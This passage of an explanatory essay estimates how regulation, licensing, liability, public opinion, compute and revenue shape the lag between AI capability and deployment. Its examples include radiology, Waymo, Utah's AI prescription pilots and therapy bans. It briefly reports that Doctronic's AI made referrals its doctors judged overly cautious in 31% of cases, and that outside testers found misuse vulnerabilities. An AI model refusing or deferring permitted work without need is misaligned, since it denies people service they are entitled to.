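The forecaster then adjusts for the chance that the milestone is never reached. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that AI will eventually do half of office work and, if it does, a 50% chance that this happens by 2048. The overall chance by 2048 is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the overall chance reaches 50% only in a later year.

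The remaining adjustments account for how AI differs from earlier technologies. The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which he says arguably took up to forty years (*Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, 2025). However, licensing and liability laws could slow AI's spread.

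## Estimating delay from regulation, licensing, liability and public acceptance

Lags taken from motors and computers need a further adjustment for work that the law reserves for people, or that customers, staff or voters do not want a machine to do. Four sources of delay are worth estimating separately, because they hold back different stages:

| Source of delay | How it works | Stage it holds back | How to estimate it |
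|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | A regulator must authorise a product, such as a medical device or a vehicle, before anyone uses it | Release | Add the time needed to collect evidence to the regulator's review time, or compare a strict place with a lenient one |
| Licensing | The law reserves some work, such as prescribing drugs, for qualified people | Adoption, or depth of use if a professional must sign each piece of work | List the laws that have to change and date each change |
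| Liability | A firm that must pay for the system's errors keeps a person checking them | Depth of use | Compare the cost of checking with the claims it prevents |
| Public acceptance | Customers, workers or voters refuse | Adoption and depth of use; voters can also block release | Look at what people do, and at when agreements expire |

These obstacles leave capability arrival almost untouched, although a developer that cannot sell its system has less money for research. They also overlap with the time that the technology needs anyway. Suppose, with invented dates, that a diagnostic system becomes reliable enough for hospitals in 2031. If legislators permit it in 2029, the law adds no delay. If they permit it in 2034, the law adds three years, even if they started debating it in 2024. In general,

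legal delay = max(0, L − C)

where L is the year in which the law first allows a use and C is the year in which a system is good enough for it. C is the harder one to establish, because there is little evidence of how well a system does work that the law has kept from it.

### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, Fortune). Those ten years have passed, and the average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists by that year, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

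Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction, which was about capability, from his advice, which depended on deployment. A doctor who began specialist training in 2016 would finish in about 2021 and then work for about thirty years, so the advice was good only if hospitals were going to hand the work to AI soon after AI could do it. Hinton's own account of his prediction has since shifted from capability to deployment. In an interview for Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he recalled predicting that radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore" in about five years.

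Approval has not kept AI tools out of radiology. By the end of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,451 AI devices, 1,104 of them for radiology, according to RT Medical's *Radiology Maintains Dominant Position in Medical AI*. IntuitionLabs reports that the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 entries by September 2026. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study that found few devices in many other specialties, including some that treat many patients. Since the same agency authorises devices for all specialties, the difference probably has more to do with where AI works well than with the law.

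The number of devices does not show that a hospital could legally have replaced its radiologists, because the FDA authorises each product for a stated purpose, usually to help a doctor with a particular kind of image or finding. But in 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a doctor reading them. Developers could therefore have sought the same kind of authorisation in radiology if they had a system good enough to qualify.

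A trainee doctor argued in The New Republic that Hinton's forecast failed because deep learning could not do what a radiologist does. Hinton partly agrees. He says in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* that he focused too narrowly on image analysis, and that AI is making radiologists more efficient instead of replacing them. Most of the delay since 2016 therefore seems to come from missing capability. Legal requirements could account for more of the delay if AI learns to do the rest of the job, because a system that reads every kind of scan would need approval for each use, and hospitals would still need a licensed doctor to sign the reports.

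Approval can also keep hospitals permanently behind the best models. If a developer needs two years of trials and the regulator takes a year to review them, every new system is three years old when hospitals start using it. The FDA can reduce this gap by approving certain updates in advance.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis allow a better estimate because some US states had strict rules and others had almost none. In October 2015, Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, gave a blind man a ride through Austin, Texas, with nobody else in the car. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. California did not allow Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023.

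Arizona had almost no special rules for driverless cars, so Waymo could have opened there as soon as it thought its cars were ready. The five-year delay from 2015 to 2020 was therefore mostly due to limited capability, plus the company's own caution. San Francisco followed nearly three years after Phoenix. That gap is an upper limit on the delay from California's rules, because the city's streets are also harder to drive in than the Phoenix suburbs. The law therefore explains at most three of the eight years between the Austin ride and paid service throughout San Francisco.

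The service has grown quickly since then. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities with the service in September 2026, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

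Even where Waymo has permission to operate, it opens its service in stages. In Dallas it started in February 2026 with people from a waiting list, and had carried nearly 150,000 of them by the time it opened to everyone in August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). By then it had not begun driverless tests on the city's freeways. In October Waymo also opened to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Any estimate of the deployment lag would have included the six months in Dallas, but repealing a law would not have removed them. Repeal also would not fix the problem in Hubbard's title, that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California.

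### Diagnosis by AI

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science comparing its diagnostic AI, MAI-DxO, with general physicians on simulated cases, where both could ask questions and order tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

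The physicians in this study could consult reference materials, which answers one criticism of the version that *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced the year before. In that version, the AI scored up to 85%. The 21 doctors scored 19.9% and could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The newer study's emergency cases answer another criticism, that the AI might be good only at rare diseases.

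The law allows such a system to do much less than it can do in the simulation. In the United States, software that diagnoses patients on its own is generally a medical device and needs FDA authorisation for a stated use, which is hard to define for a system that might diagnose anything. Software that only advises a doctor can avoid this requirement if the doctor can check the reasons for its advice. State law adds a second barrier, because diagnosis is part of the practice of medicine. Utah has relaxed its rules more than most states, but even there an AI tool may diagnose only where an agreement with the state expressly allows it, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. One such agreement covers mild acne.

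Not all of the difference between acne and 83% of the hardest cases is legal delay. In a simulation, every question gets an answer and every test gets a result, whereas real patients forget symptoms and somebody has to examine them. Many real patients have nothing seriously wrong, so a system that looks for rare diseases could send healthy people for needless tests. AI appears to have passed doctors at diagnosing patients from information it can ask for, but hospitals don't yet know how often it would harm patients if it worked alone. They can legally collect much of that evidence by having doctors check the system's diagnoses.

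### Prescription renewals and therapy

Utah is collecting this kind of evidence for prescriptions. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, from the law firm Quarles, explains that state laws mostly assume a licensed human prescribes. A 2024 act lets Utah waive such rules for one company at a time. The state's agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, began in October 2025 and covers renewals of 191 common drugs.

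The agreement has three phases. Doctors first approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, then check renewals soon after the AI issues them, and finally check only a random sample. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations, and either the first or a second doctor agreed with 97%. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors thought 31% of those referrals were overly cautious. These results come from the company's own physicians, and the sample was small.

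Seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in the first phase. The state had made the next phase harder to reach by raising the requirement from 250 filled prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of drugs. The first term was due to end in October 2026, and the state may grant up to two one-year extensions.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused the next day because doctors were still reviewing every decision, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The pilot also depends on the federal government. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. A later administration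 could reverse that position.

Utah went further in September 2026 by letting Nolla Health's system issue first prescriptions for acne creams. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In the same article, law professor Sara Gerke points out that a state can waive only its own laws, which leaves open whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

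Several U.S. states have restricted AI in therapy. A 2025 Illinois act, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), allows only licensed professionals to conduct therapy offered to the public, including therapy delivered through AI. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000, or up to $15,000 under a similar Nevada law, according to *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026). *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as well. All of these laws were due to be in force by the end of August 2026 except Rhode Island's, which starts in January 2027. The restrictions vary by state. Tennessee's law, for example, bans systems that present themselves as qualified professionals. Utah allows therapy chatbots that disclose that they are AI and protect users' data.

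For renewals, the law was a complete barrier until Utah lifted it, and some of the remaining delay is the time needed to find out whether the system is reliable. In therapy it is harder to separate the delay caused by law from the delay caused by limited capability, because a state can ban AI therapy without first running a trial. The bans may also not reduce the use of AI by much. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* points out that people in Illinois can still ask a general chatbot for help. A forecaster who counts only licensed services would find almost no AI therapy in the state, and might miss a great deal of it in chatbot conversations.

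In early 2023 DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", planned to have a chatbot tell a defendant what to say in traffic court through an earpiece. Its founder dropped the plan after state bar officials warned him that he could be prosecuted. Licensing rules may not have delayed a capability that already existed, since the Federal Trade Commission later found that DoNotPay had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer.

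### Who pays when the system is wrong

Where AI may do the work, a firm can still decide to keep a person checking it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor's check costs $4 per renewal, that unchecked renewals cause one successful claim in every 100,000, and that the average claim costs $500,000. If checking prevents half the claims, it saves the firm

0.5 × $500,000 / 100,000 = $2.50

per renewal. That is less than the $4 it costs, so the firm stops checking. But an insurer that has never seen a claim of this kind may fear that the true rate is five times as high. Checking would then appear to save $12.50, and the insurer would insist on it. In this example it is the insurer's uncertainty, and not the AI's error rate, that keeps the doctor in place.

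This uncertainty could last for years. Michelle Mello, a health law professor, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether the company behind an AI bears the responsibility that a prescribing doctor normally would, mostly because no one has brought them a case. Insurers learn the risk from claims, but few claims can arise while doctors check everything. Utah's pilots assign responsibility in advance. Every prescription goes out under a doctor's licence, and the company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside its own money. Doctronic says it has such a policy. Affordable insurance is one of the better signs that liability will not delay deployment for long.

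A forecaster can estimate this delay by asking how many unchecked cases an insurer would need to see. If the true rate is one claim in 100,000, a million cases would produce about ten claims, which is enough to set a rough price. A pilot with a few hundred patients cannot provide enough data, however well it goes.

### Customers, workers and voters

Polls suggest a lot of resistance to AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

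These poll answers are weak evidence of what customers will do. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still take a driverless taxi, and Waymo's busiest month in California came just before the AP-NORC poll. Waiting lists, repeat purchases and requests for a human are better evidence. Utah's pilots should produce figures on requests for a human, because patients may ask for one at any time.

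The polls are better evidence about people as voters than as users of AI, and voters can turn general unease into a law that binds everyone. This can happen quickly, as two states passed the therapy laws in 2025 and five more did in the first half of 2026. If a large majority in the polls is uneasy about AI, a forecaster could raise the estimated probability of new restrictions without assuming that the same majority will refuse to use it.

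Workers can delay automation through their contracts, which have expiry dates. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, ratified a six-year contract in February 2025 that keeps an existing ban on fully automated terminals and equipment. The contract expires in September 2030. It permits partly automated cranes, with job protections, so the ban limits how far ports automate more than whether they automate.

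September 2030 is the earliest likely date for full automation at these ports, but the expected date is later because the union has already kept the ban through one renewal. Suppose each new six-year contract has a 70% chance of keeping the ban. The chance that it ends in 2030 is then 30%, and the chance that it ends by 2036 is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, so the median date is 2036. Automated terminals operated in other countries, such as the Netherlands, in the 1990s, so very little of this delay is due to missing capability, although high building costs would have held back some ports even without the ban.

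### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and now ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). DeepMind released its experimental cyclone model that same month, so first use came within weeks of release.

None of the four obstacles applied. The Center needed no regulator's approval to consult another model, and its own forecasters still issue the official forecast, so the public did not have to accept a new forecaster. Nor did the Center have to reorganise its work, because its forecasters already compared several computer models for every storm. Forecasters learn within days which model was right about a hurricane, so trust could grow in one season, whereas doctors may have to wait years to learn whether a treatment decision was a mistake.

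Depth of use has risen more slowly. Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that early in the 2026 season DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. Forecasters would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's track, but they had reasons not to, since a model that does well on average may fail on an unusual storm, and a wrong warning can lead to deaths. This is still a measurable gap between capability and deployment in a field where no law requires one.

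### Whether rules also speed deployment

Critics of the rules argue that they keep useful systems from people who have no good alternative. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural health care. A ban on AI therapy is based on comparing chatbots with qualified therapists, but many of these people would otherwise see nobody. Excessive caution also causes problems within pilots, such as the referrals that Doctronic's doctors thought unnecessary.

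Defenders reply that checks find problems while they are still easy to fix. During the Doctronic pilot, the state removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the permitted list. An outside team found potential vulnerabilities when it tried to misuse the system, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, though the office judged that existing safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. A serious accident could delay deployment far longer than a review would. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks. General Motors, which owned Cruise, gave up on its robotaxis a little over a year later.

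The Cruise case supports both sides. California had approved Cruise's expanded service only two months before the accident, so approval did not guarantee safety. But Waymo, which had received the same approval on the same day, kept operating and growing. Regulators could distinguish between the two companies, partly because the rules required both to report on their cars.

Rules that delay deployment are most likely to be worth the delay when they produce evidence. Utah's phases produce agreement rates, incident reports and a stated condition for moving to the next phase, all of which regulators in other states can use. A ban produces no such evidence, so legislators who banned AI therapy would know no more about it five years later. Openness also matters. Utah's medical board complained that it had learned of the Doctronic pilot only after launch, and the state has since had to set up a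 joint working group with the board. No pilot has yet reached its last phase, so it is still unknown whether staged rules bring wide deployment sooner overall.

### A worked estimate for family doctors

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will handle half of the prescription renewals that US family doctors now deal with, with no doctor checking each one first. The calculation begins with how much of the work AI could take over where the law allows it. Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. If the company adjusted it to accept the referrals that doctors thought overly cautious, the figure would be

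72% + 0.31 × 28% ≈ 81%

If one patient in ten insists on a doctor, AI handles 73% of renewals in a state that permits it. For AI to handle half of all renewals nationally, the states that permit it must account for 50 / 73, or about 69%, of the national total. Utah and a few other small states would fall far short of that share.

The table gives three sets of guesses for the remaining steps:

| Step | Fast | Central | Slow |
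|---|---|---|---|
| AI is reliable enough to renew prescriptions unchecked | 2027 | 2028 | 2032 |
| A first state makes its permission permanent | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 |
| States with 69% of renewals have followed | 2030 | 2037 | 2051 |
| AI handles half of renewals nationally | 2032 | 2041 | 2059 |
| The same milestone if no law had prevented it | 2029 | 2032 | 2040 |
| Delay due to law, in years | 3 | 9 | 19 |

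The central date for a permanent law is 2029 because Doctronic's agreement with Utah can run until October 2028 with both extensions, and the state legislature next meets in early 2029. The largest uncertainty is how long other states would take to follow, estimated at 3, 8 or 20 years. States copied one another's therapy laws quickly, but those laws protect an existing profession, whereas this one would take work away from one. A closer precedent is allowing nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) to treat patients without a doctor's supervision. Many states still do not allow this decades after the first ones did, so the slow case is 20 years.

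The last step allows 2, 4 or 8 years for clinics and pharmacies to adopt the system once the law permits it. The central case adds no separate delay for liability, because insurers would be gathering claims data in the early states while the later ones were still debating. Liability would add a delay if most states had to wait for a court ruling. Reimbursement might cause a further delay. Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, lists it among the problems that people in health care have asked the state to examine, along with liability and unlicensed practice.

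In the central case, the law accounts for 9 of the 13 years between a reliable system and the milestone. A better model would therefore hardly change the date, but a federal law that overrode the states could bring it forward to the early 2030s. The forecaster also has to allow for the possibility that states that together account for more than 31% of renewals will refuse permanently. If the chance of that is 25%, and the chance of reaching the milestone by 2041 is otherwise 50%, the overall chance of reaching it by then is 0.75 × 0.5, or about 38%.

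Prescription renewals are only a small part of a family doctor's job, and probably one of the first parts that legislators will let AI do. Utah's AI office says it is less willing to test uses where a wrong answer would cause greater harm or harm that is harder to undo. Its first agreement on new prescriptions came about a year after the one on renewals and covers only creams for mild acne. Estimating when AI will do half of the whole job would require a similar table for each of the doctor's main tasks, weighted by the hours each takes, and most of those tables would start later than this one.

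## Judging whether AI will spread faster than earlier technologies

Motors and computers spread slowly, and how far the same will be true of AI depends on what slowed them down. If people and organisations change slowly whatever the technology, AI will spread slowly too. But if earlier technologies were slow because they needed new buildings, or because the first versions did not work well, AI could spread much faster once it can do the job.

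### The case for a long lag

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for a lag of decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they do expect AI to transform the economy. They think invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them) and diffusion each have their own speed limit. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with programming. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the innovation. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and everyone might have software made to suit them, but only much later.

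AI spreads most slowly where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that errors can stay hidden until a system is in use. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it flagged were ones doctors had already spotted.

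Developers also need feedback from real work to make AI useful, as the tax team did. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, and firms are reluctant to share private data. Developers may therefore have to gather this feedback separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

Software can reach everyone on the day of its release, but people may take much longer to start using it. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, writing that "deployment is not diffusion", where "deployment" means release. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Access alone had not been enough for wide use, but the remedy was a software update, which is much quicker than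 rebuilding a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, but some of their evidence doesn't support that. For example, a hospital that stops using a tool because it misses two-thirds of cases is responding sensibly to a bad product, and might adopt a good one quickly.

### The case for a short lag

Most office workers already have the equipment they need to use AI. A firm can subscribe for a month and cancel, whereas a factory owner who wanted the full benefit of electric motors had to pay for a new building.

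AI can also help to install itself by reading manuals, connecting old programs and explaining the new system to staff. In a made-up example, installation takes eight months of technical work and four months of approvals. If AI does the technical work ten times faster, the total falls from 12 months to 4.8. Further improvements in AI could then save at most 0.8 months, because approvals would still take four.

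In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took this argument further with the idea of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that would join a firm like a new remote employee, use the same software and messaging tools, and work on projects independently. A firm would not have to redesign its work around such a system. Aschenbrenner thought AI's economic value might jump when drop-in remote workers arrived, because many firms would not have finished adapting to earlier, weaker systems.

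Swapping a steam engine for an electric motor saved factory owners little money, because energy was a tiny part of their costs. Wages are a large part of an office's costs, so an AI worker that cost a tenth as much as an employee would save a firm a lot of money even if the firm changed nothing else.

The supply of chips could still hold back deployment. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) estimates that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could together perform about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second at the end of 2024, and that a human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup>. By these estimates, the chips equalled roughly four million brains, far fewer than the number of office workers worldwide. The comparison is rough because AI may need more or less computation than a brain to do the same work. Companies have bought many more chips since then, but data centres take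 time to build. By November 2026 Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expected to incur only about half of that by the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

### Slow diffusion or missing abilities

AI's small effect on the economy so far might mean that firms are slow to use what it can do, or that it cannot yet do what they need. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues for the second explanation in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he calls the first, diffusion lag, "cope for missing capabilities", meaning an excuse.

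Patel borrows a question from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who asked how skilled immigrants can join an economy immediately. Firms hire strangers all the time, although some turn out badly and all need time to learn the job. An AI with the same abilities should be easier to hire, because it could read a firm's messages and files in minutes, and a firm that had tested one copy could trust the rest. Patel thinks firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on such AIs, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions.

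Patel thinks the main missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel answers that her work includes many such small tasks, each slightly different in every laboratory. A person learns them while working, but training a model for each one would cost more than it saved.

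Patel's own business is a useful case because he is keen to use AI and has no large bureaucracy to slow him down. He has built tools for tasks such as finding the best clips in a transcript, but they do perhaps "a seven-out-of-ten job". He still hires people because he cannot coach a model over several months as he would an employee.

In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel put his argument to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei replied that diffusion is "very real" and summed up the spread of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast". He said a developer at a large company could install it as easily as one at a start-up, but start-ups adopt it many months earlier. A large company first has to complete legal and security reviews, approve the budget and plan how to introduce the tool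 to perhaps 3,000 developers.

This is good evidence of a real diffusion lag, because small and large firms can buy the same product at the same time. It also suggests that the lag between them is months rather than decades for this product. However, Amodei was describing his own company's customers, and the tool may work less well on a large company's older and more complicated code.

Patel and Amodei disagree less than the word "cope" suggests. Amodei said he did not believe "we're basically at AGI", and he named unreliable computer use as one obstacle to deployment. Patel accepted that diffusion might cause a slight delay. Amodei's hunch was that within one to three years there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI that matches Nobel Prize winners and can do any digital work. He expected trillions of dollars in revenue to follow within one or two years, or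 five at most. Because of that uncertainty, he limits what Anthropic spends on computing. He said the company would go bankrupt if it bought $1 trillion a year of computing for 2027 and the revenue came a year late.

Patel disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor partly about where capability ends and diffusion begins. Narayanan and Kapoor treat unreliability and unwritten knowledge as obstacles that developers and firms must overcome after the invention, while Patel counts the ability to cope with them as part of the capability. Suppose, with invented dates, that AI passes tests of office work in 2028, becomes a drop-in worker that learns a job as well as a new employee in 2033, and does half of all office work in 2037. The lag is nine years if measured from the tests, but four if measured from the drop-in worker. A forecaster should therefore add a shorter lag to a date for a drop-in worker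 than to a date for passing a benchmark. Licensing, liability and the supply of chips would still delay even a perfect drop-in worker.

### What each view predicts

The last row of the table is close to what these writers have said. The others follow from their arguments.

| Event | Narayanan and Kapoor | Patel | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better model reaches firms that already use AI | Use rises slowly as people change how they work | Use rises at once if the model supplies a missing ability, and otherwise hardly changes | Use rises within months, first in small firms |
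| Developers stop improving their models | Use keeps growing for decades | Growth soon fades | Use keeps growing for a few years |
| AI can do everything a remote employee can | The economy changes over decades | Firms soon spend trillions of dollars a year on it | Revenue reaches trillions after one to five years |

### Revenue as evidence of deployment

AI companies' revenue is a fast but rough measure of deployment, because customers who give AI more work usually pay more. The usual figure is the annualised run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Anthropic's own run rate reached about $81 billion at the end of October. OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two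 months earlier, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The combined run rate was therefore about $131 billion at the end of October, 4.4 times the figure ten months earlier.

This was faster than the companies had expected. In late 2025 Anthropic projected a little over $15 billion of revenue for 2026, according to Understanding AI's *It still doesn’t look like there’s an AI bubble*. Kitson (2026) reports in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and nearly $17 billion more in the third quarter.

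You and Bye suggest that programming agents passed a critical threshold when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled in the next quarter. Large firms' approval rules and working habits are unlikely to have changed much in those three months, but the tools had improved. This supports Patel's explanation for programming, where missing abilities seem to have been the main obstacle to adoption. It is weaker evidence about medicine or law, because developers can install a tool themselves and run tests to catch many of its mistakes.

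Anthropic's revenue growth has since slowed. Revenue rose 45% from the second quarter to the third (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). Together with the first-half total, that implies a rise of nearly 150% from the first quarter to the second. The customers who gained most from programming agents may have already bought them, or fast growth may simply be harder to sustain as revenue gets larger.

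OpenAI's autumn releases offer a partial test of the table's first row. GPT-6 came out in early September and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 took 5.9% of API spending (what customers pay to use models through their own software), compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same point after its release. Customers evidently switch within weeks to a model they like, and ignore one they don't like even if it scores well on tests. But moving existing work from an old model to a new one does not increase a firm's use of AI.

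Total revenue is a better guide, and it shows no clear jump. The data company TickerTrends estimates that OpenAI's run rate rose 13.4% in the four weeks around GPT-6's release (*TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI's ARR Growth*, 2026). *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that revenue grew by 50% from the second quarter to the third, which is about the same pace, roughly 13% every four weeks. TickerTrends' estimate rose by another 9% in the following eight days, which might be a delayed effect of GPT-6, then by only 1.9% from 2 October to 25 November.

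News reports attribute much of that stall to GPT-6.2, but most of it came before the model's release. Anthropic was still growing at the time, so customers may have been giving their extra work to OpenAI's competitors. The stall therefore doesn't clearly support Patel's view that use stops growing when models stop gaining useful abilities. A cleaner test would be to track individual firms' total spending on AI before and after a better model came out.

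### Extrapolating revenue to all remote work

Erdil used revenue to estimate when AI could automate all remote work. He first worked out what that work is worth:

1. Wages are about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home earn 46% of US wages. That comes to about $7.4 trillion a year.
2. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion for the world.
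3. Other countries have fewer such jobs, so he lowered the total to $20 trillion.

He then asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion a year if it continued on its current path. If it kept growing by the same percentage, it would take 7 to 8 years. That is roughly right, since customers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024, and reaching 200 times that amount would take between seven and eight years if revenue doubled every year. But since early 2023, Nvidia's annualised revenue had grown by a steady $20 billion each quarter, or $80 billion a year. At that rate, it would take about 250 years.

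Erdil thought 250 years was far too long, but he expected percentage growth to slow. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. His median estimate for the automation of all remote work was about 20 years away, or 2045. He put the chance of it happening within ten years at around 30%.

The same method gives an equally wide range with the 2026 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is still unclear which curve to use, even after a year of very fast growth. Their combined revenue of $131 billion would have to grow about 150-fold to reach $20 trillion. That would take just under three years at the average percentage growth of the first ten months of 2026, or nearly six at the slower pace since August. If revenue instead rose by the same number of dollars each month, it would take about 160 years.

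The $20 trillion threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that firms would pay AI suppliers as much as they now pay workers. If competition pushed the price down to a tenth of the wage, AI could do all of today's remote work for $2 trillion a year. At the slower pace, OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue would reach that in about three years. Cheaper AI would probably lead firms to buy much more work, which would push revenue back up.

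### Why revenue does not measure output

Revenue shows what customers are willing to pay, which depends on what they expect AI to do for them. Some are only trying it out. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The State of AI, 2026* (2026) calls revenue from such customers "honeymoon revenue" and notes that large customers who pay by use can stop at any time. Unexplained spending also counts as revenue, including the $10 million AI bill that one executive inherited.

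Even useful spending on AI may not add to national output. Suppose two law firms on opposite sides of a case each pay for AI that writes longer and better arguments. Both need it to keep up, but the court still decides one case. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of competition to absorb much of the gain from AI in law and scientific research.

Revenue can also understate AI's value. If an accountant pays $20 for AI that saves her $500 of work, only the $20 counts as the supplier's revenue. Free use adds no revenue, and falling prices can reduce revenue even as people use AI more.

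Published AI revenue figures are hard to compare or add together. Forlini notes that a run rate may be based on revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day, and OpenAI would not say how it calculates its figure. When customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue but OpenAI counts only its share, so adding the two companies' revenue mixes different measures. Part of their revenue also comes from other AI companies, so adding up revenue across companies counts some money twice. If a tax software company charges a customer $100 and pays Anthropic $60 of that, their combined revenue is $160, although the customer paid only $100.

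Generative AI revenue is still small compared with the world economy. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole market is approaching $200 billion a year, which they put at about a thousandth of world output. If customers received twice as much value as they paid for, their net gain would be another thousandth, too little to see in growth figures. Revenue can therefore grow several-fold in a year without any visible economic impact.

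### Work that needs robots

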